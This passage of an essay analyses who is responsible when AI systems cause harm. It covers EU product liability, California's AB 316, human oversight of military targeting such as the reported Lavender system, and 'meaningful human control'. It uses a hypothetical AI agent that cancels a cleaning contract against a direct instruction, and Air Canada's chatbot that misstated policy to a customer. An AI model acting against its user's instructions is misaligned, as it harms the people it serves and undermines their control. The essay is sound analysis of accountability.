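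A provider or deployer that breaches these articles can be fined. The articles do not determine whether the individual overseer is liable to someone the system has harmed, but they could help her defend herself. A hospital that never gave her the training or authority that Article 26 requires will find it harder to argue that the mistake was hers because she made the final decision.

### Paying without fault

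Product liability avoids many of these questions because the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, and it explicitly counts software, and therefore AI, as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive, written when few people would have thought of a program as a product.

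The rule on third parties makes the most interesting comparison with the final-choice test. If someone else's act also contributed to the harm, that does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a crash like the one in Key Largo fell under the directive, and the court found the car defective, the victims could claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The driver's inattention would matter in that second dispute but would not reduce what the victims received. This is close to Kiener's view of shared responsibility.

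The victims would still have to prove a defect, which can be difficult with AI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a diagnostic system is right in 95% of cases, a single wrong diagnosis does not prove that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive helps victims by letting courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

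The directive covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or discrimination by itself, so it would not have helped the woman who complained about SCHUFA. It also doesn't regulate the doctor or the driver. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue careless users of AI as well as its makers, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. This leaves those claims to national law.

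Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, so for years courts will apply the old rules to older products. Some countries were behind schedule in June, when Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft laws in only about a third of member states. A delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, and a person usually can't rely on it against a private company until the national law exists.

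### "The AI did it"

A company could try to avoid all of these rules by treating the machine as the wrongdoer. Air Canada came close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a British Columbia small claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

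California has since barred the argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Federation of Labor Unions, among others, supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

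Like the chess convention, AB 316 does not treat the machine as a responsible party, but it doesn't settle which person or company is responsible. The developer, a company that modified the system and the person who used it cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a driver like McGee and the manufacturer could still blame each other.

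The rule is therefore narrower than it sounds. Suppose the manager whose AI agent cancelled a cleaning contract to save money is sued by the cleaning firm for negligence in California. She may not argue that the agent did it by itself, but she may argue that she took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have foreseen an agent ignoring a direct instruction to cancel nothing. The permitted argument contains much of the forbidden one, because the more autonomous and surprising an agent is, the harder its mistakes are to foresee. But it also requires her to discuss what she knew and did.

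US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy want to go further. They have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a developer would fail both of the chess convention's tests, because it would neither have made the last choice before the harm nor have intended the result. The case for holding it liable is that it built the model and is often the only party able to change how the model behaves.

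A rule like this could also let the cleaning firm sue the agent's developer, which may have far more money than the manager's small company. The firm seems to be a third party because it never agreed to deal with an agent. But much would depend on what counts as "unintended". The developer could say that an agent which cuts costs when told to is doing what its user wanted, and that the user gave it too much freedom.

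The draft is far from becoming law. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. It would also leave states free to adopt stronger rules, which its sponsors emphasise in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Until Congress passes one of these bills, an American harmed by an AI agent has to rely mainly on state law and on persuading a court that somebody was careless or that the product was defective.

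## How much control must a person have before being held responsible?

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have training, authority and support as well as the power to refuse. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made a similar demand a decade earlier, for *meaningful human control*. This means that a person has enough information, time and authority to justify holding them responsible. It is the main attempt to fix the final-choice test.

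The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group held that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that nobody had a detailed theory of what "meaningful" meant, so lawmakers and engineers did not know what to require or build.

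### Centaurs at the Pentagon

American defence planners came to the same problem partly through chess. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wanted people and machines to fight as teams, and took freestyle chess as a model. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, developed the idea in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016). He distinguished three jobs for a human: operating the weapon, stepping in when it fails, and making moral judgments about its use. A machine could do the first job while a person kept the other two. Scharre warned that the model fails when a weapon must act faster than a person can react, or when an enemy cuts communications.

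The chess model is now a weak argument that adding a human improves performance, since an engine playing alone won the 2017 freestyle event. But the human doesn't have to outperform the machine to be needed for moral decisions. A machine may recognise tanks more accurately than any officer, and somebody still has to decide whether destroying a particular tank justifies the danger to the family living next door.

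### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Simpson, hold that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally.

The tracking and tracing account extends Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines. Their theory requires that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. The first requirement becomes the *tracking* condition, and the second becomes *tracing*.

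Tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal at Wimbledon. You leave the room, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off the television, sure that he has won. But it had started to rain, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumes, he wins this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

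A weapon needs to pass a similar test. When its sensors report no children near a target, it must be true that they would have reported any who were there. The weapon must also respond to the commander's reasons, so if the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the attack must stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will do this perfectly and that somebody has to set a threshold.

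Good test results are not enough to establish tracking. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it very well. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

They leave open whose reasons the system should track, which could include those of the operator, designers, commanders or legislators. The reasons don't have to be good. A dictator's drone that reliably kills only dissidents could be under meaningful human control, and that would help establish that the dictator is to blame.

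Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so a pilot should confirm before take-off that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot skips this check, responsibility for a collision may trace back to that failure. But the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was at fault, responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

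Neither condition requires the responsible person to be the one who chose last. A weapon can satisfy both even if the officer who approves its targets understands very little, as long as someone else in the chain understands enough. Meaningful human control therefore fixes the final-choice test only by dropping the test's central claim, that whoever chose last is responsible.

### Twenty seconds for a target

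In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man. According to the investigation, the army had authorised this after manually checking a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and finding that about 90% were linked to Hamas.

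The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. The last point does not quite contradict the officer, because analysts could follow that rule and still spend only 20 seconds on each target.

If the officers' account is right, someone who approves 60 targets a day spends 20 minutes on them, and about six of the 60 are mistakes. Checking that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the system has picked a woman.

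Lavender would also fail the tracking condition. The officers said that it sometimes marked police, civil defence workers or relatives of militants because they communicated in similar ways, and sometimes marked someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In these cases, like the wolf program, it was responding to something that often accompanies the relevant property. It would have marked the same man whether he was a fighter or a rescue worker, and the officer would have approved him in both cases after confirming that he was a man.

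Tracing leads past the officer to the people who had seen the sample results and decided that one mistake in ten was acceptable and that such a short check was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a well-known case in which a captain will shoot all his prisoners unless a visitor called Jim picks one to be shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for that death to the captain, because he created Jim's choice. An army that gives an officer 20 seconds per target has also created the choice he faces.

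The officer has a weaker excuse than Jim, however. Jim saves the other prisoners by choosing, whereas an officer who approves a doubtful target may save nobody. If the army had told the officer the error rate, he also knew that some of the 60 would be mistakes, though he could not tell which six. Not knowing which six excuses him much more for a particular misidentification than for approving people at this speed day after day.

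Cases other than Lavender also raise concern. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in US operations in Iran as well as in Gaza. Assigning responsibility for that harm would also require knowing what the people who approved the attacks saw and how long they had to decide.

### The officer's duty and the commander's

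Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an officer who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If the officer doubts whether someone is a civilian, the officer must treat that person as one. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most experts regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds them anyway.

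How much verification is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. A sailor with a missile approaching can verify very little, but an officer choosing houses to bomb tomorrow night can verify a great deal. If the army itself chose the 20-second pace to get through more targets, it seems wrong to count that pace as one of the limiting circumstances.

Command responsibility covers the officer's superiors. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. They are guilty only if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Unlike the final-choice test, this rule can make a commander criminally responsible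 for an attack that somebody else chose and approved.

But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. If Lavender marks a rescue worker and the officer approves the strike in good faith, there may be no crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. The commander who set the pace then couldn't be held responsible under Article 28. A prosecutor could reply that approving targets with a known error rate and hardly any checking is reckless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge.

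### "Appropriate" judgment

Armies agree more about the law than about how to describe the human's role. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's partners use three different policy wordings, all based on the same law. The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023.

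According to the U.S. Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, the policy requires designers to make weapons that *allow* commanders and operators to exercise this judgment. It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The first requirement is about the weapon, so a weapon could meet it even if its operator approved everything without reading it. The policy does not require a human in the loop either. Just Security reports that the Pentagon recognises semi-autonomous weapons (roughly a human in the loop), operator-supervised weapons (closest to a human on the loop) and fully autonomous weapons.

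The word "appropriate" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgment for each shot than a drone that hunts people. But an officer can't use the word to show that 20 seconds is too short. The directive may not cover a system like Lavender, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that only lists people to attack is arguably not a weapon.

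The policy may be changing. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had told the military to adopt AI faster. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, his memorandum reportedly gave the department about 90 days, until roughly September 3, to update the directive. It is unclear whether a new version has come out. The military is also reorganising. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Pentagon had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

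Congress may also put the phrase into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft of the defence bill for 2027, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a stronger requirement than designing weapons that allow such judgment. The draft would also require systems that enable commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", but a commander can be given that responsibility without enough time or information to exercise judgment.

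### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three years of informal meetings before setting up a formal group of governmental experts.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and specifies some of what this requires. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The draft also calls for realistic testing, training, and measures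 against automation bias. Most of these controls apply before an attack starts, which makes sense for weapons that act too fast for anyone to supervise each shot.

It also declares that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed this but added that real accountability requires meaningful human control. The addition matters because denying that a machine is responsible does not establish that any human is responsible.

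The chair of the United Nations expert group reported that it had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. That week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to keep a paragraph on the need for a human role. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wrote that the draft captured much of what governments agreed on, but that a binding treaty would need several more elements.

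There will be no such treaty soon. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the November review conference, warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control. But the convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported or were open to one. The experts instead received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward.

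Even a binding version of the 2025 draft might not protect people from a system like Lavender. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. If a 20-second approval counts as intervention, the rules don't apply to a system with an officer who approves every target. A government could avoid the rules by adding such an officer, who would also be easy to blame.

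### Five conditions to check

"Meaningful" and "appropriate" are hard to verify, but an investigator can look for five more specific things.

First, the officer needs information: the evidence behind a recommendation, how often the system is wrong in similar cases, and a source that the system did not use.

The second is time. An army can measure how much is needed by putting known mistakes into a set of old cases and seeing how long trained officers take to find most of them. If they need ten minutes per case, 60 targets take ten hours, and an officer who has 20 minutes for all of them is not in control. The freestyle organisers addressed a milder version of this problem in 2006, when they lengthened the thinking time to help centaurs.

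The same exercise tests competence. Officers who miss most of the mistakes no matter how much time they get need better training or should not have the job.

The fourth condition is the power to refuse without penalty. The written rules will nearly always grant it, so an investigator should check whether officers who refused often fared worse than those who rarely did. A daily quota also penalises refusal. Officers in the +972 investigation described constant pressure to supply more targets.

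Finally, there should be a record of reasons, written before anyone knows the result and covering approvals as well as refusals.

| Condition | Officer, as described in the +972 investigation | Correspondence chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No requirement to look at the raw intelligence | The whole position, several engines, books and databases |
| Time | About 20 seconds per target | Often an average of five days per move |
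| Competence | Trained, but with little chance to use it | Varies, and even the best rarely improve on the engine |
| Power to refuse | Formally yes, under pressure for more targets | Complete |
| Record of reasons | None reported | The moves, but no reasons |

The officer does badly on nearly every condition. The list is also useful for tracing responsibility, because each failure points to a decision by somebody else, such as the person who set the pace or the one who decided that nobody had to read the intelligence.

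The chess player has no record of reasons either, but this hardly matters because nobody is owed an explanation for a chess move. A record lets other people find out whether the person making the decision had control and used it, though it does not give that person any control. The family of someone killed by mistake has a strong claim to that information.

The conditions are about what a person had available, whether or not they used it. An officer who has an hour for each target but spends 20 seconds has met the time condition, and is much more to blame than one who was given only 20 seconds.

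### Meeting every condition and still not knowing

A person can have all five and still be unable to judge the advice, as Simpson's commander with the surprising tank plan was. Simpson also mentions an AI pilot that beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights and had a strong tendency to shoot while flying straight at its opponent. Human pilots avoid this shot because it is extremely difficult and so dangerous that training rules forbid it. An experienced instructor could spend a week studying the AI's advice to attack head-on, with every document and no pressure, and would still be relying on a lifetime's knowledge of what human pilots can do.

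Top correspondence players are often in a similar position because they cannot tell whether the engine's first choice is better than its second. Like the commander and the instructor, they are responsible for relying on the machine and for any mistake they could have found, but not for a flaw that no checking would have revealed.

One answer is to hold the institution responsible, since it tested and authorised the system. An army can compare thousands of recommendations, which no single officer can do. International law already makes states responsible for violations by their armed forces and can require them to pay compensation. But training never includes the real enemy, as Simpson points out, so on the first day of a war the institution may not know how reliable its system is either. It can still be held responsible for deciding to use the system despite that uncertainty, and for how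 quickly it stopped using it when the mistakes began.

Another answer is strict liability, which makes somebody pay for harm regardless of fault, as manufacturers of defective products already must in Europe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable when autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war, even if no individual acted with the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Compensation would help bereaved families more than a failed prosecution would. Liability would also give armies a reason to reduce mistakes, although a rich state could budget for the payments instead.

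In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener proposes that people take responsibility voluntarily by making themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused. He argues that they can do this by saying so, just as they can give consent, even after the harm has happened. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance. A general could go to the family of the rescue worker, explain why the system marked him and what the army knew about its mistakes, and accept their questions. This would not make her blameworthy, so the proposal avoids the problem of the neighbour who volunteers to go to prison for a stranger's robbery.

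This depends on someone volunteering, and an army could send a junior spokesman who had nothing to do with the decision. The volunteer also needs to know why the decision was made. If nobody recorded why the officer approved the strike, the general can apologise, but she can't give the family the explanation they most want.
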